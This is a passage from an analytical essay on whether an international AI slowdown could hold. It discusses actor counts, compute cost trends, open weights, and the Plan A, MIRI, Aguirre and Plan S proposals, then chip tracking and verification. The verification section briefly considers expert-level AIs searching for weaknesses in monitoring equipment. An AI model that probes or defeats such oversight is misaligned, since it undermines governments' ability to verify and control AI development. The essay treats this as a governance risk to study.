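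Suppose the ten actors are companies, five in each of two countries. If both governments can make their own companies comply, the slowdown depends on two promises instead of ten, and the chance that it holds rises from 0.60 to 0.90. Real actors also influence each other. Inspections that everyone trusts, or an accident that frightens everyone, would make them more likely to comply together, so the chance that all comply could be well above rⁿ.

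### The unilateralist's curse

Someone may break a slowdown even if every actor wants what is best for the world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider N actors who could each launch a project that affects everyone. Each of them estimates the project's value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the project is actually harmful, and each actor has a probability p of wrongly thinking it worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

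1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The value of p depends on how harmful the project is compared with the usual size of the errors. If the errors follow a bell curve and the project's true value is one standard deviation below zero, p is 16%. The table gives the chance that somebody launches the project:

| True value, in standard deviations | 1 actor | 4 actors | 10 actors | 100 actors | 10,000 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
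| −1 | 16% | 50% | 82% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| −2 | 2% | 9% | 21% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 13% | nearly 100% |

In this model, the most optimistic actor decides for all, and the more actors there are, the further the highest estimate tends to be above the truth. This happens even though none of the actors is selfish or biased. Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples include Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

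A careful actor can correct for this by asking what it would mean to be the only one in favour. In one version of the model, the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1. With two actors, each should then go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. The correction works only if the actors know roughly how many others there are and the others are just as careful.

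AI developers differ from the actors in the model in two ways, which have opposite effects. They see much of the same evidence, so their errors are less independent, which weakens the curse. But Barnett argues that the leaders of AI companies got there partly because they believe in the benefits of advanced AI, so their errors probably lean towards going ahead.

The curse can also stop a slowdown from starting. If an agreement needs every signature, one actor that underestimates the agreement's value can block it, much as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. If 20 governments had to consent, any one of them could make this mistake. This is another reason to design a slowdown that needs as few actors as possible.

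### How quickly a frontier project becomes affordable

The list of capable actors will grow if training gets cheaper. Both algorithmic progress and better chips make it cheaper.

Chips are the more predictable part. Epoch AI finds that the computation a dollar buys has doubled about every two and a half years, which is a factor of 1.3 a year. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more:

- About 3 times less compute each year, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.
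- Three to four times less, in the estimates that Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.
- About 10 times less, with an 80% chance that the truth is between 2 and 50, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.
- About 60 times less, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

The estimates vary partly because data is scarce. Companies often don't disclose how much compute they used, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so some trend lines are based on only a handful of models. Epoch AI mentions one method that can give results as absurd as a 30,000-fold improvement a year. The MIRI figure also measures something slightly different: it tracks the model trained with the least compute so far to reach each level of ability. That model often comes from a follower that can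 learn from the leaders, so the MIRI figure may be better for counting the actors who could catch up.

If the compute needed falls by a factor of a each year and the price of compute by a factor of h, a project's cost falls by a × h each year. The time for a $10 billion project to become a $100 million one is therefore:

years = log(100) / log(a × h)

| Yearly fall in compute needed (a) | Yearly fall in cost, with h = 1.3 | Years from $10 billion to $100 million |
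|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.6 times | 4.8 |
| 3 times | 3.9 times | 3.4 |
| 10 times | 13 times | 1.8 |
| 60 times | 78 times | 1.1 |

Only a few companies and governments could spend $10 billion on one training project, but a great many could spend $100 million. Each further tenfold drop in cost would take half the time shown in the table.

All these rates come from years when researchers published freely and companies bought as many chips as they could. A slowdown that restricted research and chip production would presumably reduce them, while AI that automates research could raise them. A frontier project also has to pay for experiments. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI. A latecomer would have to repeat many of those experiments unless it could read or steal the results.

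Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token (a short piece of text) for using models of equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Lower prices let more people use advanced AI, but don't give them the means to build it. Customers who only rent access can't retrain the model freely, and the developer can cut them off.

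### Open models and distillation

A developer loses that control if it publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and modify the model. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

The gap depends on what one measures. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that another Chinese company, Moonshot, achieved near-frontier results with Kimi K3 in July. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and its British counterpart, found the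 model significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the latest frontier models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the typical lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months. Either lag is short compared with a slowdown of several years.

The clearest case where one holdout would be enough to break a slowdown is the release of weights for a model that could automate AI research. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a model that took 100,000 GPUs to train may run on just a few. After such a release, governments would have to watch how people used even small clusters, as well as who trained new models on large ones. Barnett therefore classes it as almost impossible to reverse. The holdout would first have to train or steal the model, so far fewer actors could do this than would benefit from it.

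Followers can also catch up by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher model's ability with only 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Because distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, it helps followers approach the leaders much more than it helps them move ahead. If the leaders stopped improving their models, the followers would soon run out of better models to copy and would have to do more of their own research.

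### A slow pace gives others time to catch up

A slow and continuous takeoff might therefore create more actors who could end it. Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind. If the takeoff lasts six months, it is over before they reach the point where it started. If it lasts ten years, they reach that point early on, and many others follow. If the cost of a model falls by a factor of 3.9 each year, the rate in the table, one that cost $10 billion at the start would cost about $11 million after five years. This is one argument for going through the takeoff soon, while only a handful of companies are at the frontier.

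In one respect, a deliberate slowdown is harder to keep stable than a natural one. When leaders deliberately hold their AI at a fixed level, followers close the gap, and more and more actors reach the point from which they could race. When progress is naturally slow, the leaders keep improving while followers reach levels the leaders have already passed. Those followers may gain dangerous abilities, but they don't necessarily threaten to overtake anyone.

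But a deliberate slowdown can also limit what spreads. Barnett proposes that governments keep chip manufacturing concentrated, track existing chips, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it. These measures work best if governments take them early. Barnett considers chips difficult to recover once they are widespread, and methods almost impossible to take back once they are published. An agreement that held AI at a fixed level while chips, model weights and methods spread freely would weaken every year. Restricting all three could keep the number of capable actors small for much longer.

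### Could thousands of people build superintelligence?

These measures depend on superintelligence needing a lot of compute. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) thinks it won't. He expects that large language models, the type of AI behind today's chatbots, will never become superintelligent, and that someone will discover a different learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain. He guesses that a single gaming GPU would be enough to train a human-level AI of this kind from scratch. He also thinks it would take 30 person-years of research or less to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence. If he is right, tens of thousands of actors could build it.

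Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. One basic design, small enough for the human genome to encode, let people invent farming, computers and rockets without anyone redesigning it for each task. He concedes that hugely profitable technologies rarely go undeveloped for many years until a sudden breakthrough, but gives a few examples, including wheels on suitcases and arguably the nuclear chain reaction.

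The history of language models suggests the opposite. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small model, one or several at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient. Even with others from the literature included, the total gain was less than 100 times at small scales.

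Most of the remaining gain came from methods that help more as compute grows. The biggest was the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which today's language models use. According to Epoch AI's summary of these experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient with 30 times more compute. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to that switch and to a better rule for balancing model size against training data. If they are right, a small developer that copies the leaders' methods gains much less from them than the leaders do.

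Small developers may also find it harder to discover such methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

This evidence has gaps. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments with at most about 10¹⁸ operations and extrapolated to 10²³, a hundred thousand times more. They also mostly left out improvements in training data. Epoch AI suspects these improvements may account for much of the recent progress, and they can help small models a great deal.

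A record of how language models improved can't rule out a method that works differently, though it does make Byrnes's scenario look less likely as a continuation of past progress. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic also makes the scenario look less likely, because it came from language models, which Byrnes expects to fall short. The brain shows that very efficient learning is possible, but not that researchers are about to discover how the brain does it. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, a later conversation prompted by the progress of Anthropic's coding tools, Byrnes still expected a qualitatively different kind of AI.

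Even a modest chance of such a discovery matters for a long slowdown, though. In 2025, Byrnes guessed that human-level AI was probably five to 25 years away. A slowdown that restricted only large training runs would leave researchers free to look for a new method on small computers. If 10,000 actors could use that method, the unilateralist's curse would make it almost certain that someone would try, even if nearly all of them thought it a terrible idea. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that agreements between distrustful rivals become impossible once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI.

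The remaining option is to restrict the research itself. Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate people who experiment with small models and publish the results that the idea isn't worth discussing. Barnett is somewhat more hopeful, because relatively few people can currently advance the frontier, and a government would struggle to recruit many of them in secret. Regular interviews with those researchers might reveal forbidden work, but they would reveal much less once AI could do the research without them.

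## What would a planned worldwide slowdown consist of?

Governments could slow AI down by limiting how many chips developers have, how large their training runs are, what research they do, or how capable their models may become. Some detailed plans let AI keep improving under a ceiling that rises over the years, while others stop new models altogether. The plans also differ on whether researchers should publish their methods or keep them secret. The choice matters a great deal if Byrnes is right that a better method could put superintelligence within reach of thousands of people.

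### Plan A, step by step

The fullest plan is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which appeared in July 2026 and is usually called Plan A. It is a year-by-year story with supplements on how each part would work. In the story, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the authors think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. They recommend this course but don't predict it. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' interview with project leader Daniel Kokotajlo, gives the authors' estimate of a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A will happen. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

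As Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A*, the story assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as they plausibly would, which includes trying to thwart the United States when that benefits them. The story therefore has to include reasons for China to sign, but it takes America's willingness for granted.

The main steps are roughly these:

1. In the late 2020s, an American president offers China a joint system for regulating AI, and China accepts.
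2. The two governments take control of the supply of new chips. Designers and factories may sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries check that they do.
3. Both countries declare the chips they already have. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records lead to most of the others. The authors estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of them.
4. Owners move these chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect.
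5. For about six months in 2029, nobody trains new large models. Existing models keep running while the governments negotiate.
6. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on how capable models may be. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount.
7. In the mid-2030s, progress stops at about the level of the best human experts in every profession.
8. Around 2040, once researchers are certain that they can make AI trustworthy, the halt ends and superintelligence follows.

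Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training the models, and people worldwide could use them. The two governments would try to get most of the improvement from larger training runs and as little as possible from better methods, because a secret project can copy methods but not data centres. During the halt, the expert-level AIs would work in guarded data centres under constant supervision. Their main task would be research on how to make more advanced AI do what people intend. If that problem were still unsolved in 2040, the halt could continue for as long as necessary.

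Alexander gives several reasons for moving forward instead of stopping for fifty years. The deal would probably collapse before then, and the hidden 1.5% of chips would eventually be enough for a dangerous secret project. Waiting would also leave people exposed for longer to dangers that AI might help remove, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

Plan A is slow only in comparison with an intelligence explosion. In the story, the world economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans still have jobs. Governments eventually limit growth to about one doubling a year by selling a fixed number of permits for chips and robots, and they pay the proceeds to citizens. They do this partly because unequal growth could restart the arms race by other means. Alexander's example is an American economy growing by 150% a year beside a Chinese one growing by 100%.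 If the two started at the same size, the American economy would be about nine times as large as the Chinese one after ten years ((2.5/2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3). An agreement to equalise AI ability would do little to reassure China in that case, so the two countries have to agree on growth as well.

### Whose consent Plan A needs

The deal would start with two governments. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo expects it to eventually include every country that has a major AI programme or controls part of the chip supply chain. Each government, rather than a world regulator, would regulate its own companies, and the other governments could check how it did so.

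Other countries would join later as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. They would probably not be content with this, since the two powers would be deciding when most of the world's workers lose their jobs, and the observers would have no veto. But a government that refused would have few chips to pursue any alternative.

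One part of the plan does depend on two smaller countries. If the deal broke down, the chips built during it would be an overhang. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this danger to filling a city with firewood. The plan is therefore meant to let each side destroy the other's new data centres without starting a war. In the story, America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada. Both hosts would have to accept that a foreign power might attack or seize buildings on their soil, and the plan offers them money, jobs and a share in the AI economy in return.

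Consent inside the United States may be harder to get. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of the supplements, expects the leading AI companies and large parts of the executive branch to oppose its central rule that developers must publish their research.

### Should developers have to publish their research?

Under this rule, "total research transparency", companies would do all their training and experiments in special research data centres. The public could see almost everything that happened there, including code, training methods, results and the reasoning that AI models write out as they work. Anyone could buy computing time in these centres and run experiments on the newest models. Model weights and some training data would stay secret. Data centres that only run models for customers would work much as they do now, and most conversations with chatbots could remain private.

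The authors' main argument for making research public is that governments would otherwise regulate badly. Officials would have to decide when to raise the ceiling, which new algorithms to ban, and whether a line of safety research is worth the extra capability it brings. If developers keep their research secret, the only outside experts officials can ask are employees of the companies they are regulating. If the research is public, academics, rival companies and courts can check the companies' claims. The authors favour publication because they think bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects.

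Publishing training records is also meant to prevent abuses of power. A company could train its models to favour its owner's interests, or a government could order it to, and users might never notice. Published records would make that much harder to hide. They would also make cheating on the deal riskier, since a cheat can't predict what thousands of outsiders will look for in the logs.

Publication would also weaken the motive to race. A company now develops a better method partly because its competitors won't have it. The supplement's example is AI that reasons in strings of numbers, which people can't read, rather than in words. Many researchers think this would be dangerous, but each company has a reason to work on it in case another does. If every company could see and copy the others' work, developing such AI would bring little advantage. In Gan's model of three racing companies, competition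 for the commercial prize caused most of the danger, and publication would shrink that prize.

It probably wouldn't remove the reward for finding new methods, though. The first company to use a method still has a head start, and researchers often want to publish. Google DeepMind and, in its early years, OpenAI allowed publication to attract them. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader reports that Romeo Dean, a team member, accepted this point and agreed that slowing algorithmic progress would have to depend mainly on regulation, with transparency as a backup.

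The most serious objection is that nobody can undo publication. A government can change a limit on chips, but once a method is public, every secret project has it for good. In Byrnes's scenario, where somebody finds a way to train superintelligence on a few gaming chips, a rule of total transparency would give everyone the method on the same day.

The supplement compares the rule with three alternatives. Under "filtered transparency", auditors from both countries watch researchers work inside a secure area, and only approved reports come out. But the researchers go home and remember what they learned. Under "algorithmic security", they can't leave or communicate with anyone outside. That would protect their methods better, but outsiders couldn't meaningfully oversee the project. The third alternative is to ban large-scale AI research, so that there is nothing new to leak.

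The authors guess that about 67% of progress in algorithms would leak under total transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. They call these guesses very rough and say that they aren't security experts. Still, the numbers help to show what publication would cost. Suppose that official developers' methods need a times less compute each year, and that a secret project gets a share L of this progress, measured in factors of ten. After t years, leaks alone will have made the project more efficient by a factor of:

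a^(L × t)

Over ten years, this gives:

| Rule | Share that leaks | Gain to a secret project if methods improve 3 times a year | Gain if they improve 1.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | about 1,600 times | about 6 times |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | about 175 times | about 3.4 times |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | about 5 times | about 1.4 times |

Publishing everything gives a secret project nine times as much as filtered transparency would at the faster rate, but less than twice as much at the slower rate. So publication is fairly safe only if governments have already slowed the research down. The paper makes the same point when it describes preventing new algorithmic secrets as the main protection against leaks.

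One commenter on the announcement would prefer secrecy, with rules for AI similar to the limits the United States has placed on publication about military radar since the Second World War. The proposal includes security clearances, criminal penalties, and Chinese officials permanently present in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Researchers build on each other's published ideas, so the field would move more slowly if they couldn't share them. Another commenter points out that if the laboratories then discovered a very efficient route to superintelligence, both governments would know about it, and each could use it in secret. The first commenter agrees that this would still probably end in extinction, and values secrecy mainly because it delays the discovery.

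One reason to start with filtered transparency is that governments could publish everything later, but couldn't take back what they had already published. The advantage of filtering shrinks over time, since nearly half the methods would get out anyway, and filtering leaves fewer people able to catch a regulator's mistakes. How much it helps also depends on what kind of method researchers find next. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that the most important past improvements helped large developers much more than small ones, and a hidden project would gain less from methods like these. In Plan A, regulators steer companies towards such improvements where they can, but nobody can be sure in advance that the next discovery will be one of them.

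### MIRI's agreement: stop until it is safe

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI published in November 2025, would halt progress towards superintelligence rather than pace it, until developers can continue without risking catastrophe. People would keep the AI they already have. The United States and China would lead a coalition of member states.

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and puts those between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. That is 20 times the limit, so no company could legally train another model with even that much compute. Existing models could stay in use, but companies could give them only limited further training.

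Anyone who owned more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips would have to keep them in a facility that inspectors monitor. This threshold fits the limits on training. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, so 16 of them would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with slightly fewer chips could do small experiments unobserved, but could hardly train a forbidden model without waiting years or collecting more chips.

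Because better methods would weaken these limits over time, MIRI's draft agreement also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Under Plan A, researchers would instead publish such work where regulators allowed it.

If the ban works, MIRI's plan is better protected against a discovery like the one Byrnes expects. But the ban also intrudes much further into ordinary science, because governments would have to decide which machine learning papers are dangerous, and many researchers who have never used a large data centre would have to change what they work on.

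A new international organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would keep track of chips, carry out inspections and adjust the technical limits. The agreement would have no end date. A member could withdraw after giving 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to help inspectors confirm that it couldn't build dangerous AI after leaving. A government that signed would give up more than it would under most arms treaties, because leaving wouldn't restore its freedom to race.

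The agreement would need nearly every country to comply, but it would start with the consent of far fewer governments. The coalition would need to include the United States and China, and its inspectors would need access to chips wherever they are. Countries that stayed outside would face pressure to comply.

### Aguirre's limits and a cap on electricity

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed much higher limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). No training run could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP, and no AI system could run at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. He wants people to keep building AI tools, but not autonomous systems that match or exceed humans in general ability.

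A cluster of 100,000 H100s performs about 10²⁰ operations a second, so it would take 10⁷ seconds, or almost four months, to reach Aguirre's training limit of 10²⁷ operations. That limit is a thousand times MIRI's, and no developer was known to have passed it when Aguirre wrote.

A training limit alone wouldn't stop a company from running many copies of a model it has already trained, or from running it very fast. The limit on running speed would keep the company from turning that model into an unlimited workforce of AI researchers. Regulators would have to apply the limit to the combined speed of copies that work together, however, or a developer could run a hundred copies that are each just under it.

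Aguirre would have manufacturers build the limits into the chips, so that they would apply even to buyers in countries that had signed nothing. The plan therefore depends mostly on the governments of the countries that design and make chips. If the limits were never lowered, they would allow more capable AI each year as methods improved, as MIRI's would without a ban on research. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, 10²⁷ FLOP would be enough in five years to do what takes 2.4 × 10²⁹ now.

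A cap on the electricity that new data centres may use would be simpler. Officials already approve large connections to the power grid, and a site with 100,000 H100s draws roughly 150 megawatts, which is hard to conceal. Inspectors would not have to look inside any computers. But the cap would restrict a data centre that helps doctors as much as one that trains the next frontier model, and it would not restrict existing chips. It would also weaken as chips become more efficient. If computation per watt rose by 40% a year, the same power supply would provide about 29 times as much compute after ten years.

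A power cap would also need more countries than Aguirre's limits. If the United States and Europe refused new data centres, companies could build them in the Gulf states or anywhere else electricity was available. Either all these countries would have to adopt the cap, or the chipmaking countries would have to stop selling chips to those that didn't. Used alone, the cap comes closest to needing the near-universal agreement the objection describes.

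Governments could instead limit the share of compute that companies use for research. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo suggests that the United States might require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. This would slow the development of new models while leaving most of the business intact, though inspectors would have to know what each data centre was doing.

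### Plan S and dismantling the chip industry

The AI Futures Project includes a full shutdown, Plan S, as an alternative to Plan A, and one of its members writes that Plan S "might even be better". Under Plan S, companies may keep using existing models and building data centres for them, but nobody may train new models. Kokotajlo thinks life would still change a great deal. Even if AI stopped improving today, he expects businesses to spend the next 20 years finding uses for it, with effects on the scale of the internet's.

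The project's main doubt about Plan S is that even a well-run shutdown could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and the race would then begin again. Its preferred version of Plan S would stop progress, give the world several years to plan, and then let progress resume, which is quite close to Plan A.

One commenter on the announcement proposes a shutdown that would be much harder to reverse. Governments would destroy a large share of the world's AI chips, the factories that make them, and the machines that print the finest circuits. They would also break up the expert teams so that their knowledge would be lost. The commenter thinks that if the deal later collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again, and could use that time to negotiate a new deal.

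There is some evidence for a delay of this length. Another commenter notes that China has been working since about 2019 on its own version of ASML's most advanced machine. Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in 2025, and the Chinese government aims to make working chips with it by 2028. If it meets that target, the project will have taken about nine years, even with experienced staff and a functioning industry abroad to learn from. But a government in a race for superintelligence might spend far more than China has.

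The reader who proposed dismantling prefers it to Plan A on the practical grounds that regulators are bad at judging methods. In the reader's example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about some new training data, and its model seems slightly more intelligent than before, although the standard tests don't show it. An American agency with 200 employees, some of whom joined over environmental concerns, starts asking questions, but European and American companies copy the technique before it gets an answer. The reader doubts that such an agency could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, but trusts governments to find and destroy large machines.

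The project replies that a smaller chip industry makes hidden chips more valuable. In Plan A, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, so a secret project with 100,000 has 0.05% of the total. If everyone else had destroyed their chips, the same 100,000 might be enough to dominate the world. The reader answers that governments frightened enough to blow up their own factories would be unlikely to start such a project, and that GPUs tend to fail after about five years. Neither side claims to know which effect is larger.

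Dismantling would require the biggest sacrifices from countries that have done little to cause the race. Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to give up companies on which their economies depend, and Taiwan also values its factories because other countries want to protect them. Under Plan A, the same companies would keep operating and sell to licensed customers. A commenter proposes a middle course called "Plan A*", in which governments would let research continue but restrict the supply of chips so heavily that progress slowed on its own, perhaps for 15 to 30 years.

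### How many governments must sign?

| Plan | Main limits | Who enforces them | How long they last | Whose consent the plan needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | How capable new models may be, and progress in methods | Each government, with auditors from the other side | About ten years, or longer if safety research isn't finished | The US and China first, then chipmaking countries and hosts for new data centres |
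| MIRI's agreement | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, dangerous research, unmonitored chips | An international body and member governments | Until development is safe | The US and China to lead, and access to chips everywhere |
| Aguirre's limits | 10²⁷ FLOP for training, 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running AI | Governments, through limits built into chips | Indefinitely | Countries that design and make chips |
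| Power cap | Electricity for new data centres | National and local authorities | Until governments lift it | Every country that could host large data centres, unless chip sales are restricted |
| Plan S | All new large models | Governments, with inspections | From several years to decades | The US and China, and their control over other countries' access to chips |
| Plan S with dismantling | Chips, factories and chipmaking machines | The governments of chipmaking countries | 10 to 20 years even after the deal ends, by its proposer's estimate | As for Plan S, plus Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands |

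All of these plans, except a power cap on its own, rely on a few governments using their control of chips to restrain everyone else. If they keep that control, premise 4 of the objection is too strong.

The few governments that matter would have to agree to much more than a single limit. Under MIRI's agreement, members make the hardest decision at the beginning and afterwards mainly have to comply. Under Plan A, the US and China have to agree on a new limit each time they raise it, as well as on which methods to ban and how fast their economies may grow, and either could refuse at any point.

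The last and largest decision comes before superintelligence arrives, when the two governments would give AIs the final say over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons, so that no leader could use them in a coup or a sudden war. Elected politicians and China's leaders would still make ordinary policy. A government might well accept inspectors in its data centres in 2029 but refuse in 2040 to give AIs the final say over its nuclear weapons.

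## Could cheating be detected and deterred?

Any of these plans would probably begin with two governments that expect each other to cheat. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander calls the deal "trustless", meaning that each side should be better off keeping it even if it thinks the other is trying hard to break it. This requires each government to notice violations early and be able to respond in a way that harms the cheater more than cheating could benefit it.

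### Finding the chips

Inspectors would start at the factories, because so few companies design and make AI chips that their production records cover nearly every chip in the world. Their sales records show who first bought the chips, and under Plan A, customers would also need permission to resell them. Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on Astral Codex Ten, compares the plan's licences and inspections to US regulation of drugs such as Xanax, whose makers and sellers also have to register and admit inspectors.

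Some of these rules already exist. In January 2026, as part of a policy of selling certain chips to China, the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to check who their customers are and how well those customers guard the chips. Chipmakers must also send chips to an independent laboratory to confirm that they are no more powerful than reported. But rules like these mainly help with future sales, and customers already own millions of chips.

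Scher and colleagues would look for those by combining sales records with mandatory reporting, intelligence work, whistleblowers and checks on power consumption. They would also allow challenge inspections, which are visits to sites that one government finds suspicious. The United States and China could each gather their own evidence, so neither would have to trust an international body's findings.

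A site with 300,000 H100s would use as much electricity as about 375,000 American homes, and satellites can photograph its buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. But nobody can tell from outside how many chips a building holds or what they are computing. Inspectors on site can count the chips, compare serial numbers with the factory's records, and seal the racks so that nobody can remove a chip unnoticed.

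Ordinary phones and laptops are a poor substitute for AI chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that someone would have to link 5–10% of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful training run spread across many locations reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. If the total computing power of consumer devices doubled, which on current trends would happen in the mid-2030s, Plan A would tax the devices or have manufacturers redesign them so they couldn't train AI.

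### Telling training from ordinary use

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. Thousands of chips work together to train a large model, and after every step they exchange the corrections they have calculated. A much smaller group of chips can answer a customer's question without contacting the rest of the data centre. Inspectors could therefore look for training by metering the cables between groups of chips. They could also replace fast connections with slow ones, which would make large training runs impractical but still let the chips serve customers.

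This distinction is becoming less clear. Developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which look much like ordinary use. Running AI systems to do research also looks like ordinary use, even when they are designing their own successors.

A stricter method is to check the work itself. The data centre logs every job and gives inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered an entry. Inspectors then choose entries at random and rerun them on a computer that both sides trust. If a share s of the entries is false, the chance that n checks find at least one of them is:

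1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If 1% of the entries are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding one. The log also has to account for all the time the chips were running, or the operator could leave the forbidden jobs out.

Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information, such as a company's methods or its customers' data. To limit leaks, the trusted computer could report only whether a job matched its log entry. Engineers still have to build much of this equipment, and Alexander expects that work to take one to two years.

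| Method | What inspectors can learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | How many chips exist and who first bought them | In use, with gaps |
| Satellite images and power records | Where the large data centres are | Available |
| Inspectors on site | How many chips a data centre holds | Possible now, if governments grant access |
| Meters or slow connections between chips | Whether large-scale training is likely | Needs development |
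| Checks on logged work | Which programs the chips ran | Needs development |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether people know of forbidden projects | Available, but unreliable |

The cost is small by the industry's standards. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, put it at less than $10 billion for the initial hardware, plus 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre, which is $10–100 million for a $10 billion data centre.

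The main uncertainty is reliability rather than cost, because no state has yet tried to defeat this equipment. Forethought doubts that it could be very reliable against a determined government, especially one with millions of expert-level AIs searching for weaknesses. Forethought suggests that developers everywhere train their AIs to refuse to search for these weaknesses, but admits that this is tricky because the engineers who improve the equipment also have to look for them.

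### How many chips could stay hidden?

Plan A estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox similarly estimate that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. But even 1.5% of the world's chips is a lot of compute. Of Epoch AI's world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, it is 300,000, about a quarter of what Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Of the 200 million that Plan A assumes for the start of 2029, it would be 3 million.

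These are all the missing chips in the world, and one government would probably control only some of them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese organisations have access to the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s. If China hid 1.5% of that, it would have the equivalent of about 42,000 hidden H100s.

Outsiders can't yet count chips this precisely. ChinaTalk estimates China's total at 1.8 million to 4.8 million, a range of 3 million, which is ten times the number of chips that inspectors are assumed to miss worldwide (300,000). Some of China's compute is also in foreign data centres that Chinese customers use over the internet.

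Smuggling adds to the doubt. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, or about 1.5–8% of the world's total. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. In September, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted chips worth about $13.4 million in total. It also found that the owners of Southeast Asia's largest reported importer of Nvidia hardware, which bought $4.6 billion worth between 2022 and 2025, may have ties to China.

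So export records alone would not support the 98.5% figure. But American officials now have to trace these chips without China's help, whereas under a deal China would declare them and inspectors could visit the sites. The estimate depends heavily on that access, and also on how many chips either government sets aside before inspections begin.

### Why would a small gap take a decade to close?

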